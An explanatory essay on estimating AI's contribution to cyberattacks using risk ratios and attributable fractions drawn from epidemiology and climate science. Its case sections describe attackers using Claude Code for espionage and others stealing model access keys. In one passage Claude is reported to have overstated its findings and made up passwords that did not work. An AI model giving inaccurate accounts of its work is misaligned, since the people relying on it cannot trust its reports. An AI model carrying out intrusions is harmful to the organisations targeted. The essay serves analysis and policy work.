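# Estimating how much AI contributed to real cyber and biological attacks

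## What it means for AI to have contributed to an attack

When someone uses AI to break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon, investigators can often find out what the AI did. To judge how much it contributed, analysts also need to work out how much more likely or more damaging the attack became because the attacker had AI. This means comparing the attack with the counterfactual, which is what the same attacker would have managed without AI. Nobody observed the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it. Most of the methods for doing so come from older fields, including climate science, epidemiology and engineering risk analysis.

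### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, detected a group of hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the rest: it mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten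 minutes.

These figures describe how much of the work AI did, which doesn't tell us how much more likely it made the intrusions. AI may do nearly all the work in an attack that would have succeeded without it. It can also do a small part of the work that the attack depends on, just as a burglary that takes all night may depend on two minutes of a locksmith's help.

Several facts about GTG-1002 suggest that it could have broken into some of the same networks without Claude. Anthropic described the group as well resourced, and its toolkit consisted overwhelmingly of open-source programs that security testers already use. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripting could achieve "similar efficiencies".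 Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* likewise thought that AI agents automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. Later evidence weakens their other objection, that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs. But that result is weak evidence about what a state-backed team could have done by hand in 2025.

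Claude also hindered the attackers. It overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The sustained activity on Anthropic's own service also exposed the group. Without Claude, the campaign might have moved more slowly and lasted longer. This evidence does not settle how much Claude mattered. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group 100 out of 100 on a scale of concern, but that scale does not predict success, so the score does not settle the question either.

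### The basic quantities

Exposure here means an attacker's use of AI in a given attack or attempt, much as epidemiologists speak of a person's exposure to smoke. Let P1 be the probability that the attack happens, or that it succeeds, with AI, and P0 the same probability without it. Both must refer to the same kind of attacker, the same kind of target and the same period. The period matters because an intrusion that AI brought forward by three months counts as an additional attack in a one-month window but not in a one-year one.

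Two simple quantities follow:

Risk ratio = P1 / P0

Attributable fraction = 1 − P0 / P1

Suppose that 100 similar attacks use AI and ten succeed, and that without AI four would have succeeded. Then P1 is 0.10 and P0 is 0.04. The risk ratio is 2.5, and the attributable fraction is 1 − 0.04/0.10, or 60%, because six of the ten successes are in excess of the four expected without AI. The fraction would be zero if AI made no difference, 100% if success was impossible without AI, and negative if AI made the attackers less likely to succeed, as unreliable output could.

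If "a handful" meant four intrusions among GTG-1002's 30 targets, P1 is roughly 0.13. The attributable fraction is then 25% if the group would have broken into three of the 30 without Claude, and 75% if it would have broken into only one. Both results are compatible with the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which the calculation does not use.

Severity is the harm that a successful attack does, and analysts need to state it separately, in money, deaths or some other unit. A risk ratio doesn't measure severity or show how common the attack was to begin with. A rise from one in a million to 2.5 in a million has the same risk ratio as a rise from 4% to 10%. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues argue for expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

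### Who did it, and what they could have done anyway

In cybersecurity, "attribution" usually means identifying the attacker. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, while a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. Resolving that dispute would not by itself give an estimate of P0. Climate scientists use "attribution" to mean estimating how much warming changed the odds of a heatwave, which is much closer to the question here.

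The attacker's identity is still evidence of how much AI contributed, because a government's hackers have colleagues, money and practice to fall back on, while a lone activist may have none of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers and got inside at least 14. It is hard to believe that one person would have come close to that total without AI, whereas a state service plausibly could have.

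AI is also making this evidence harder to get. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI-written code and messages lack the stylistic habits analysts use to recognise a group. Anthropic has stopped treating sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. An analyst may therefore know that an attack used AI but know very little about the attackers, whose unaided ability P0 is supposed to measure.

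### Choosing what to take away

"Without AI" can mean without the one model that the attacker used, without any model from the same company, without any generative AI (the kind that produces text, code or images), or without AI above some level of capability. Each choice gives a different P0, and so a different attributable fraction for the same attack.

In a hypothetical case, a small criminal group tries to steal a logistics firm's customer database with the help of a leading AI model and has a 0.20 chance of success.

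| What the crew loses | What it falls back on | P0 | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one model it used | Usually a rival company's model | 0.18 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Every model that can carry out long tasks by itself | Simpler chat assistants | 0.10 | 2 | 50% |
| All generative AI | Scripts, older hacking tools, its own skill | 0.04 | 5 | 80% |

All three fractions are correct. A company deciding whether to withdraw a single model needs the 10%, while someone asking how much generative AI as a whole has contributed to this kind of crime needs the 80%. If an analyst reports that "AI accounted for 80% of the risk" without naming the counterfactual, readers may apply the number to the wrong decision.

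The figure of 0.18 depends on substitution, meaning that an attacker switches to another model, tool or helper when one AI system is unavailable. If the crew has a seven-in-eight chance of finding an equally good model and otherwise has to work without AI, P0 is 7/8 × 0.20 + 1/8 × 0.04 = 0.18. The easier the switch, the less any one model appears to matter, so the contributions of separate models do not add up to the contribution of AI. If two models were perfect substitutes, each would have an attributable fraction of zero, even though removing both would cut the crew's chances by four fifths.

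There is good evidence that attackers switch models. The person who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 used both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CSIS. Anthropic found several groups running publicly available attack software that can be connected to a model. One group stole access keys for several AI companies' models in a single intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may also prefer open-source models because no provider monitors their use. GTG-1002 connected Claude to its tools through an open standard, so another model could in principle have replaced Claude.

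Substitutes are rarely perfect, however. The group that stole the keys also tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Their persistence suggests they could not easily replace it with another model. Exposure to a particular model can also be hard to establish. One fraudulent reseller sold "Claude" access but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker among those customers would have used generative AI without using Claude, and might have believed it was Claude.

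Some counterfactuals describe actions that someone could take. For example, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off access. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical files that let anyone run it, copies stay in circulation, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses. An analyst can still ask what attackers would have done without a published model, but nobody can now reverse the decision to release it.

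#### Whether defenders lose their AI too

Defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software and to spot intruders, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from GTG-1002. A counterfactual that removes AI only from the attacker leaves these uses in place. It is the natural choice for judging what the attacker gained, and the figures in the table are based on it.

Comparing the real world with one that has no generative AI gives a broader measure of the technology's effect on security. Suppose the logistics firm relies on an AI system to watch its network. Without AI on either side, the crew's chance of success might be 0.08 instead of 0.04, and the attributable fraction would fall from 80% to 60%. If the defenders' AI were good enough, P0 could rise above 0.20 and the fraction would be negative, meaning that AI had made this crime less likely overall even though it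 helped the criminals.

### Marginal risk

This comparison came up in AI policy during a debate over open models. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department had to report to the President on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights, and researchers disagreed sharply about how dangerous such models were. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that the debate focus on marginal risk, meaning the extra risk of misuse from open models beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. Some of the same researchers had made this recommendation in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

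The method proposed by Kapoor and colleagues begins with a specific threat and a specific kind of attacker. The analyst describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with AI of their own, and states the assumptions. The order matters in biology, for example, because an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

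They then applied the method to two threats. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, but little for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for that. The finding on software flaws reflects the models of early 2024. In 2026 Anthropic described a group whose automated research with Claude produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. Claude is a closed model, so the case is evidence about generative AI in general more than about open weights.

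Estimates of marginal risk predict what a release would add, while studies of real attacks look back at what AI contributed. Both make the same comparison and face the same difficulty choosing a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical rates and case studies, and then how much they add. Companies have been less consistent in their choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own last model and competitors' models. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks specifies a comparison "without generative AI", while OpenAI's doesn't specify a comparison.

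Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, a world with perhaps only 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They worry that every new model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total danger keeps growing. For example, if each of ten successive models raises attackers' chance of success by 10% over the model before it, each has an attributable fraction of about 9% against its predecessor. Together, the ten models multiply the chance by 2.6, so their combined attributable fraction is 61% against a world without any of them.

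The post-AI baseline has some merit, because one company's restraint may achieve little if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already on the market. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept this reasoning but show that it depends on several assumptions. The company must know what its rival's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work. The risk must not grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and attackers must not be able to do more with two models than with either alone. The Mexican case casts doubt on the last assumption. As late as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations of open models do not systematically compare them with existing alternatives.

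### Three ways for AI to add harm

A probability per attack leaves out how many attacks there are. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm in a year, for one type of attack, as a product:

Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

AI can raise any of the three terms. The harm it adds is the product with AI minus the product without it.

Suppose that without AI, criminals would make 100 attempts a year, 4% would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $500,000, for an expected loss of $2 million. With AI, they make 300 attempts and 6% succeed, at the same cost per success, for an expected loss of $9 million. Based only on the chance of success per attempt, the attributable fraction is 1 − 4/6, or 33%. Based on total harm, AI accounts for $7 million of the $9 million, or 78%.

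The $7 million does not divide neatly between the two causes. More attempts alone would have added $4 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $1 million. The remaining $2 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. The effects are easier to separate as ratios, because tripling the attempts and multiplying the success rate by 1.5 multiplies the harm by 4.5.

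For cyberattacks, AI may change the number of attempts more than any other term. Anthropic argues that cheaper labour makes more targets worth attacking, and describes one group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Claude may also have helped GTG-1002 most by increasing the number of attempts. Without Claude, a capable team might have had much the same chance against any single network but lacked the staff to work on 30.

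Evidence on success rates tends to cover only one step of an attack. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones, a figure that CSIS quotes. The risk ratio for a completed theft could be much lower than this ratio for clicking if later defences stop most intruders, whichever kind of email they used.

AI's effect on harm per success is less straightforward. Anthropic judges that AI has left attackers' potential payoffs largely unchanged, and says that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in its 2026 report. Anterola and colleagues hold harm per success fixed in their main calculations for cyberattacks. But AI can change what a thief does with stolen data. The French-speaking activist used AI to build a search engine that combined the data the activist had stolen with tens of millions of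 records from other breaches. Anyone could use it to look up people linked to a political movement by name. Without the search engine, the same break-ins would probably have done those people less harm.

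## Comparing the odds with and without AI, as climate scientists do for extreme weather

Climate scientists have been estimating P0 for individual disasters for more than twenty years. Their method, probabilistic event attribution, compares how often a type of event would happen with and without global warming. They have to estimate the frequency without warming because they cannot observe a planet that never warmed, just as nobody can observe GTG-1002 working without Claude. The steps carry over to attacks fairly well, but the data and models behind them much less so.

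### The 2003 heatwave

The idea grew out of a question Allen (2003) asked in *Liability for climate change*, which was whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), credits Allen with the climate version of the formula for the attributable fraction, in which P1 is the probability of an event in today's climate and P0 its probability without human influence.

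A year later, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied the formula to a real event in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They did not try to determine whether warming had caused the heatwave, calling that "an ill-posed question" because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate (quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004). A common analogy, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats in a critical 2025 review of the field, is a die weighted to land on six twice as often. When a six comes up, nobody can tell whether the weighting produced it, only that the weighting made it more likely.

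Stott and colleagues studied average summer temperature across a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. They set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, which only the summer of 2003 had passed since records began in 1851. They used a climate model to estimate how likely a summer was to pass that threshold with and without human influence on the climate. Their best estimate was that human influence had increased the risk fourfold, an attributable fraction of 75%. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range around this estimate as a factor of 2 to 10, or a fraction of 50 to 90%. Stott and colleagues' main conclusion was more cautious than their best estimate. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

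Stott and colleagues' result depended on an assumption, noted by the IPCC, that warming had raised the average summer temperature without making summers more variable. There was some evidence of a weak increase in variability, which would also have made extreme summers more likely. Anyone studying attacks has to make a similar assumption about how AI changes their severity. AI might make every attack slightly worse, or it might leave most attacks unchanged and make a few far worse. The second possibility produces many more disasters for the same change in average severity.

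### From heatwaves to attacks

World Weather Attribution, a research group that has carried out dozens of these studies, often within weeks of a disaster, has published its procedure. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) lists eight steps: decide whether to study an event, define it, look for a trend in the observations, check the climate models, estimate the change with several models and methods, combine the results, examine how exposed and vulnerable people were, and communicate the findings. An analyst of attacks could work in much the same order.

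#### Choosing the event

Philip and colleagues advise choosing events by the harm they did and never by the expected result. Even then, some bias remains, because warming makes some events rarer, which leaves fewer of them to study. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* argues that "a cascade of selection effects" distorts the field's overall results.

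Selection bias is a worse problem for attacks than for extreme weather. Many of the best-documented cases come from AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own models, so every case in those reports involves AI. Researchers could get a fairer sample by first collecting, say, every theft above a certain size and then checking which thieves had used AI.

#### Defining it

No event repeats exactly, so the researchers define a class of similar events. They choose one measurable quantity, an area and a period, and set the threshold at the value the event reached. For a storm, they might take the highest three-day rainfall along the US Gulf Coast and estimate how the probability of at least that much rain has changed. For attacks, the class could be thefts of at least $1 million from companies in one country in one year.

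World Weather Attribution usually measures the weather rather than the damage, because damage depends heavily on how well people have prepared. Heat deaths in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans following the 2003 heatwave. Financial losses from attacks also depend on preparation. A company with good backups may lose little in an attack that would bankrupt another company. If companies improve their backups over several years, losses may fall even as AI makes attackers more dangerous. Counting intrusions or stolen records would avoid some of this problem, but insurers and governments usually want to know the financial losses.

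#### Estimating the odds in the actual world

Philip and colleagues would like to have 150 years of consistent observations, but they rarely do. They warn that if a weather station misses fewer days than it used to, it will record more extremes even though the weather has not changed. A record of attacks would show the same false increase if a new law made companies report breaches, or if tools for detecting intruders improved.

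Extreme events are rare, so researchers commonly fit a curve to more moderate events and assume that the worst ones follow it too. They also have to consider other explanations for any trend they find. Philip and colleagues report, for example, that changes in the roughness of the land surface seem to affect winter storms in Europe much more than climate change does. A rise in cyberattacks since 2022 could likewise have several causes besides AI.

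#### Estimating the odds in the missing world

Researchers either use the climate of the late nineteenth century as a stand-in for a world without human influence, or run climate models with the human influence removed. Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, points out that nobody has observations from the simulated world to check the model against.

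For attacks, possible stand-ins for today's world without AI include the years before generative AI, present-day attackers who don't use it, experiments in which only some people have AI, and expert judgement. Each differs from that world in some way. For instance, companies in 2021 ran different software and had different defences from companies in 2026.

#### Comparing and stating the uncertainty

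Philip and colleagues prefer to use several models because the spread of results gives some idea of the uncertainty. Pall and colleagues (2011) report uncertainty in a useful way. Their study of the autumn 2000 floods in England and Wales found that greenhouse gas emissions had raised the risk by more than 20% in nine out of ten cases, and by more than 90% in two out of three. These increases correspond to attributable fractions of more than 17% and more than 47%. Readers who need to be nearly certain can use the lower figure, and those who can act on a probable effect can use the higher one.

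### A worked example with large losses

Suppose that without AI, 10 attacks a year would each cost the victim at least $1 million, and that the share of them costing more than x million dollars is 1/x. Half would cost more than $2 million, a tenth more than $10 million and a hundredth more than $100 million. Attacks above $100 million would therefore happen 10 × 1/100 = 0.10 times a year, or once a decade on average.

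If AI raises the number of attacks to 15 a year and changes nothing else, the rate of attacks costing more than $100 million is 0.15 a year and the attributable fraction is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or one third. If AI also doubles the loss from each attack, the attacks that now cost more than $100 million are those that would have cost more than $50 million without AI. These are one attack in 50, so the rate is 15 × 1/50 = 0.30 a year and the attributable fraction is two thirds.

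| | Attacks a year | Loss per attack | Rate above $100 million | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | As before | 0.10 | – |
| AI adds attacks | 15 | As before | 0.15 | 33% |
| AI adds attacks and doubles losses | 15 | Doubled | 0.30 | 67% |

The same change can also be expressed as an increase in the size of losses. Without AI, attackers cause a loss above $100 million once a decade. With AI, that threshold rises to $300 million, because 15 × 2/300 is also 0.10. Shepherd notes that regulators tend to think in terms of size, as when they require a flood barrier to withstand a 200-year event. A bank deciding how much money to hold against a cyberattack would find the $300 million figure more useful than the two thirds.

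These results depend on how quickly large losses become rare. If the share of attacks above x million dollars fell as 1/x² instead of 1/x, the rate above $100 million would be 0.001 a year without AI. With AI, assuming 15 attacks a year and doubled losses, it would be 15 × 1/50² = 0.006, so the attributable fraction would be 83% instead of 67%. Shepherd calculates that when temperatures follow a bell curve, a small shift can change the frequency of a very rare event (three standard deviations from the average) by nine times the percentage by which it changes the event's size.

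The attributable fraction is not the share of the damage that AI caused. Suppose that AI doubles every loss but adds no attacks, and that the share of attacks with losses above x falls as 1/x². Attacks above $100 million become four times as frequent, which gives an attributable fraction of 75%, although AI caused only half of each victim's loss. The Breakthrough Institute's *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather* criticises a *Nature* article for this kind of mistake. The article argued that if emissions make a flood ten times as likely, 90% of the damage from that flood is attributable to the emissions.

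The example also shows that a few large attacks are weak evidence of AI's effect. At a rate of 0.10 a year, the chance of seeing exactly one attack above $100 million in five years is 30%. At 0.30 a year, it is 33%. An analyst who sees one such attack in five years has learned almost nothing about whether AI tripled the rate. A change in the number of smaller attacks would be detectable sooner. If AI raised the number of attacks above $1 million from 10 to 15 a year, the five-year total would rise from about 50 to about 75, and chance alone typically moves a count of 50 by only about seven. But to apply that result to attacks above $100 million, the analyst would have to assume that AI had affected large and small attacks in the same way.

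### How the definition changes the answer

Shepherd warns that the ratio of P1 to P0 can be very sensitive to the choice of event. Suppose two of the 10 attacks above $1 million in the world without AI are payment frauds and eight are network break-ins. AI raises the number of frauds to seven and has no effect on break-ins. The attributable fraction is then one third for all 15 attacks, 71% (1 − 2/7) for frauds alone, and zero for break-ins.

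The narrow figures are more informative here, since a bank can do more about fraud if it knows that AI's whole effect is in the narrow class. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and eventually too few to estimate anything. A definition can also determine the result in advance. If the class is "frauds in which an AI imitates an executive's voice", none could happen without AI, so P0 is zero and the fraction is 100%. That figure doesn't show whether the same criminals would have stolen the same money with a forged email.

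Philip and colleagues mention that climate researchers can define a weather event in a way that makes the signal of climate change as strong as possible. In their own studies, they define the event by either the most extreme aspect of the weather or the aspect that best matches the harm. An analyst could similarly define a class of attacks by its victims and losses before examining what the AI did.

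### Starting from the event itself

Some climate scientists prefer what they call the storyline approach, in which they start with an event that happened, take some of its circumstances as given, and trace the chain of causes to work out how one factor changed the outcome. For a hurricane, they might model the storm with the same track and surrounding weather but cool the sea to its pre-industrial temperature. The Cato Institute cites one such study, which found that Hurricane Ian brought 18% more rain in 2022 than it would have in a pre-industrial climate. The study did not estimate how likely a hurricane like Ian was to form.

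Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, illustrate the difference with old statistics on Prussian cavalrymen killed by horse kicks. Over 20 years, the number of deaths per unit followed the pattern statisticians expect of rare accidents, and from the army's point of view the deaths were a matter of chance. But each death also involved a particular horse and a particular soldier, and the commanding officer could probably have thought of something to do differently that day. Lloyd and Shepherd consider both accounts valid. They add that a probability calculated for a class of events does not answer a question about a single event in that class.

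Shepherd's main argument for storylines is that some parts of the climate are much harder to model than others. Scientists are confident that warmer air holds more water, but much less sure how warming changes the winds that steer storms. If they include every uncertainty about the winds, they will often detect no effect, even where the warmer air clearly made the rain heavier. A storyline holds the winds fixed, so scientists can report how the warmer air affected the rain.

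The proposal met with considerable hostility. Lloyd and Oreskes, who study how science works, describe some of the resistance as "quite bitter and polemical" in *Climate Change Attribution*. They compare the storyline approach to an autopsy. They accept that it may overstate the human contribution to extreme weather, but say the older method may understate it, and they want scientists to choose between the two case by case.

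An analyst who considers only some of AI's effects could overstate its contribution to an attack. When heavy rain flooded parts of Germany in 2013, the warmer air caused by climate change should, on its own, have turned a one-in-200-year rainfall into a one-in-120-year one. But in simulations that also allowed the winds to change, the overall likelihood stayed the same. Similarly, Claude's speed may have helped GTG-1002, but using Claude also exposed the group to Anthropic's investigators. An analyst who holds the chance of detection fixed will miss that disadvantage.

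Philip and colleagues also warn that almost any change to the conditions behind an extreme event will make it weaker in a model, because those conditions were close to ideal for producing it. For example, cooling the climate in a model may prevent a storm that warming would also have prevented. They recommend trying a change in the opposite direction as a check. A lot also went right for the attackers in a successful intrusion, so an analyst who removes the AI from a reconstruction and sees the attack fail should try other changes too, such as a different operator or even a better AI model. If the attack also fails in those cases, its failure without AI is weak evidence that the AI mattered.

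#### Whether one event can be attributed at all

In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, the political scientist Pielke (2025) rejects attribution for single events altogether. Pielke accepts that scientists can detect changes in weather statistics and find their causes. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow until the weather is completely different. Pielke argues that without human influence on the climate, Hurricane Dorian would not have existed in 2019, and there might have been another hurricane that day or none. Pielke compares asking what Dorian would have been like without that influence to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married someone else. Pielke therefore thinks a study that simulated Dorian over a cooler sea tested how a model behaves and did not show what caused the storm or its intensity.

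This is a good argument against the claim that Dorian itself would have happened without warming but with less rain. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a storm like Dorian drops more rain over a warmer sea, which can be true whether or not Dorian would have formed without warming. It does not count against claims about how often a class of storms occurs.

Pielke's objection applies to some attacks more than others. Criminals who scan the internet for any vulnerable company might have attacked different companies in a different week without AI, so it makes little sense to ask how a particular break-in would have gone without it. Spies with orders to get into one ministry would probably have attacked the same ministry anyway. Unlike storms, attackers often have plans they would pursue even without a particular tool, and in that respect a single intrusion can be a better subject for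 this kind of study than a single storm.

#### Which approach suits a single intrusion

The storyline approach is the better place to start for a single well-documented intrusion. Investigators often have logs of what the AI did at each step, and can ask what the same people would have done at that step with their other tools. For GTG-1002, they would take the operators, their toolkit and the 30 targets as given, and might conclude that without Claude the group would have needed more staff or more time to attack the same targets. That conclusion assumes the group would have chosen all 30 targets without AI, but it might have chosen fewer.

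A storyline can easily be plausible but untested. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) follows a procedure from injury law that guards against this. The investigator lists every plausible explanation for the harm, looks for tests that would distinguish between them, and weighs all the relevant evidence. For an intrusion, the alternatives might include a stolen password, an accomplice inside the company, or a flaw that existing software could have found without AI.

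The probabilistic method is better suited to decisions about many attacks, such as how much insurers should charge or whether a new safeguard is worth its cost. Neither approach directly gives the probability that a particular intrusion would have failed without AI. Estimating this "probability of necessity" requires further assumptions. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) calls for more studies that apply several approaches to the same event. That would be sensible for a major attack too, provided the analysts state which question they used each approach to answer.

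### When equally good models disagree

Estimates for single events can also depend on which model researchers use. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested this on California wildfires from 2003 to 2020. They trained several machine-learning models to predict whether a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They then reran each model on the same days with conditions adjusted to a pre-industrial climate, and compared the two predictions to get a risk ratio for each day.

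The models were about equally good at distinguishing extreme days from ordinary ones, scoring between 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But on two thirds of the extreme days, some models estimated that climate change had raised the risk while others estimated that it had lowered it. On a typical extreme day, the highest risk ratio was 4.66 times the lowest.

When Chou and colleagues combined the days, the differences between the models' results nearly disappeared. Every model estimated that climate change had raised the risk, and the highest estimate was only 1.18 times the lowest. Using all the models together, the researchers attributed 17.5% of the current risk of extreme fire growth to climate change, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 27%.

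This is because the record shows only whether a fire grew past the threshold on a given day. Many different sets of daily probabilities fit such a record about equally well, and their differences largely average out over hundreds of days. Records of intrusions have the same form, with each attempt marked as a success or a failure. Someone could train a model on thousands of attempts and use it to estimate the chance that one of them would have succeeded without AI. The wildfire results suggest that the average over many attempts might be fairly dependable, but the figure for any one attempt would not be. Chou and colleagues warn that in a court case, each side could choose the model that favoured it.

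They also tested the models on simulated fires, for which they knew the right answer. Skill at ranking days by risk was a poor guide to whether a model's attribution was accurate. Calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, was a much better guide. But it too became unreliable when the researchers moved from the pre-industrial climate to a much hotter future one, because the training data included few days like that. A model trained on recent attacks would have a similar problem if hardly any of the attackers in its data had worked without AI.

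### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate models calculate temperature and rainfall from the physics of air, water and heat, so scientists have some reason to trust them even for a world that nobody has observed. Researchers have no comparable equations for what a ransomware gang would do without AI.

Even with physics to rely on, climate scientists get much weaker results for some kinds of weather than for others. The National Academies report the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold. Confidence is lowest where records are short or where the event, such as a thunderstorm or tornado, depends on small-scale processes that global models do not capture. Estimates for attacks face both problems. The record is short because generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022, and an intrusion may succeed because of a detail as small as one server that nobody updated.

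The past is also a worse substitute for a world without AI than for a world without human-caused warming. World Weather Attribution can use the late nineteenth century as its baseline because natural influences have had very little effect on global temperature since then. Many things besides AI that affect attacks have changed in a few years, including the software that companies run, the defences they buy and the ease of collecting a ransom.

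The most important difference from weather is that attackers react to people's defences. Suppose that without AI, criminals would carry out six large attacks a year on banks and four on hospitals. With AI, they carry out three on banks, which have bought AI defences, and 12 on hospitals, which have not. The attributable fraction is 67% for hospitals and −100% for banks, which would have suffered twice as many attacks without AI. For all 15 attacks together, it is 33%. Someone who studied only hospitals would correctly find that AI had tripled the attacks on them, but might not realise that some of those attacks would otherwise have hit banks. If the hospitals then bought the same defences, the criminals might move again, and the estimate would be out of date. Analysts can reduce these problems by including the targets attackers are likely to turn to and by repeating the estimate often.

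People who study attacks can run randomised controlled trials, the usual standard for testing a drug. They can give some volunteers an AI system, leave others without one, and compare how well the two groups do at parts of an attack in a safe setting. Lloyd and Shepherd note that such trials are impossible in climate science, since there is only one planet.

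## Estimating the share of all attacks that AI accounts for

The attributable fraction covers only attacks that used AI. Governments and insurers often want to know the population attributable fraction, which is the share of all successful attacks that would not have occurred without AI. It depends on how much AI helps the attackers who use it and on how many attackers use it. For example, a system that makes an attack ten times as likely to succeed accounts for only a small share of attacks if very few attackers use it.

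Epidemiologists have used this measure since the 1950s, when they applied it to find how much lung cancer was due to smoking. If O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected had nobody been exposed, the fraction is (O − E)/O. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives an early example, in which Richard Doll estimated that 1,875 of 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales would still have occurred if nobody had smoked, so smoking accounted for 83%.

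### Two formulas for the same share

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year to break into companies in one country.

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Without AI | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

The risk ratio is 3. If the AI-assisted attempts had succeeded only as often as the others, there would have been 50 successes instead of 90. AI therefore accounts for 40 of the 90, or 44%. Among the 60 AI-assisted successes, the attributable fraction is 40/60, or 67%.

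Morton Levin published a formula in 1953 that needs only the risk ratio, RR, and the share of attempts that use AI, p. Out of N attempts, those without AI produce N(1 − p)P0 successes and those with AI produce Np × RR × P0. The total is N × P0 × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without AI it would have been N × P0. Dividing the difference by the total gives:

Population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

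For the table, this is 0.4 × 2 / (1 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.8/1.8, or 44%.

Miettinen's formula starts from the successes. If pc is the share of successful attacks that used AI, and a fraction (RR − 1)/RR of those would not have succeeded without it, then:

Population attributable fraction = pc(RR − 1) / RR

Here pc is 60/90, so the result is 2/3 × 2/3, again 44%.

Miettinen's formula is often more practical for attacks, because many failed attempts go unnoticed and nobody knows p. One way to estimate the risk ratio it needs is to compare the break-ins with a sample of failed attempts, much as Doll's estimate relied on comparing lung cancer patients with other people. This comparison gives the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI (60 to 340) by the odds without it (30 to 570). The odds ratio is 3.35, compared with a risk ratio of 3, and gives a fraction of 47%. Mansournia and Altman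 accept the odds ratio as a substitute only when the outcome is uncommon. At a success rate of 9% the error is small, but it would grow if attackers succeeded more often.

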